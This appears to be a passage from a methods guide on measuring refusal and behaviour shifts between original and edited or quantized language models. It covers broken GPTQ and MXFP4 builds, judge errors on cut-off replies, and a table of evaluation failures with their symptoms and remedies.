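Some builds are broken. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a loss 9.3 nats per token above the original's, compared with 0.08 for the AWQ build, and Kaya excluded it. The MXFP4 build of the same model had a subtler fault. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, it failed to stop after its answer and wrote the user's next message. A judge that reads the whole output may then label an invented conversation.

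Cut-off replies are a more common problem. In Kaya's forced-start test, the judge's labels differed from the human labels on 27.9% of the replies that reached the length limit and on 12.9% of those that ended before it. Reasoning models can also reach the limit before they answer. Kaplan reports these cases separately, because counting them as refusals would make a model that had only become more verbose look more cautious.

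| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken build | Loss far above that of similar builds; incoherent text | Rebuild before testing behaviour |
| Model does not stop after its answer | Replies contain an invented message from the user | Fix the build or the prompt format |
| Length limit too low | The shift changes when the limit is raised | Raise the limit for both models |
| Models run on different servers | The original's own rate differs between sessions, by up to 3 points in Kaplan's tests | Run both models on the same server in the same session |
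| Judge has changed | New labels on replies that people have already labelled | Judge both models' replies again |
| Judge misreads one model's style | Accuracy on human labels differs between the models | Correct each model's rate separately, or change the judge |
| Original's replies were unusual by chance | The edited model and the null build shift by similar amounts in the same direction | Sample the original again |
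| Prompts selected using the original's replies | The original's rate moves when it answers the same prompts again | Use only new replies in the comparison |
| Paraphrases counted as separate prompts | Changed labels cluster in a few requests | Calculate errors by request |
| Stopping at the first significant result | The shift disappears when the planned sample is complete | Use a betting test, or wait for the full sample |
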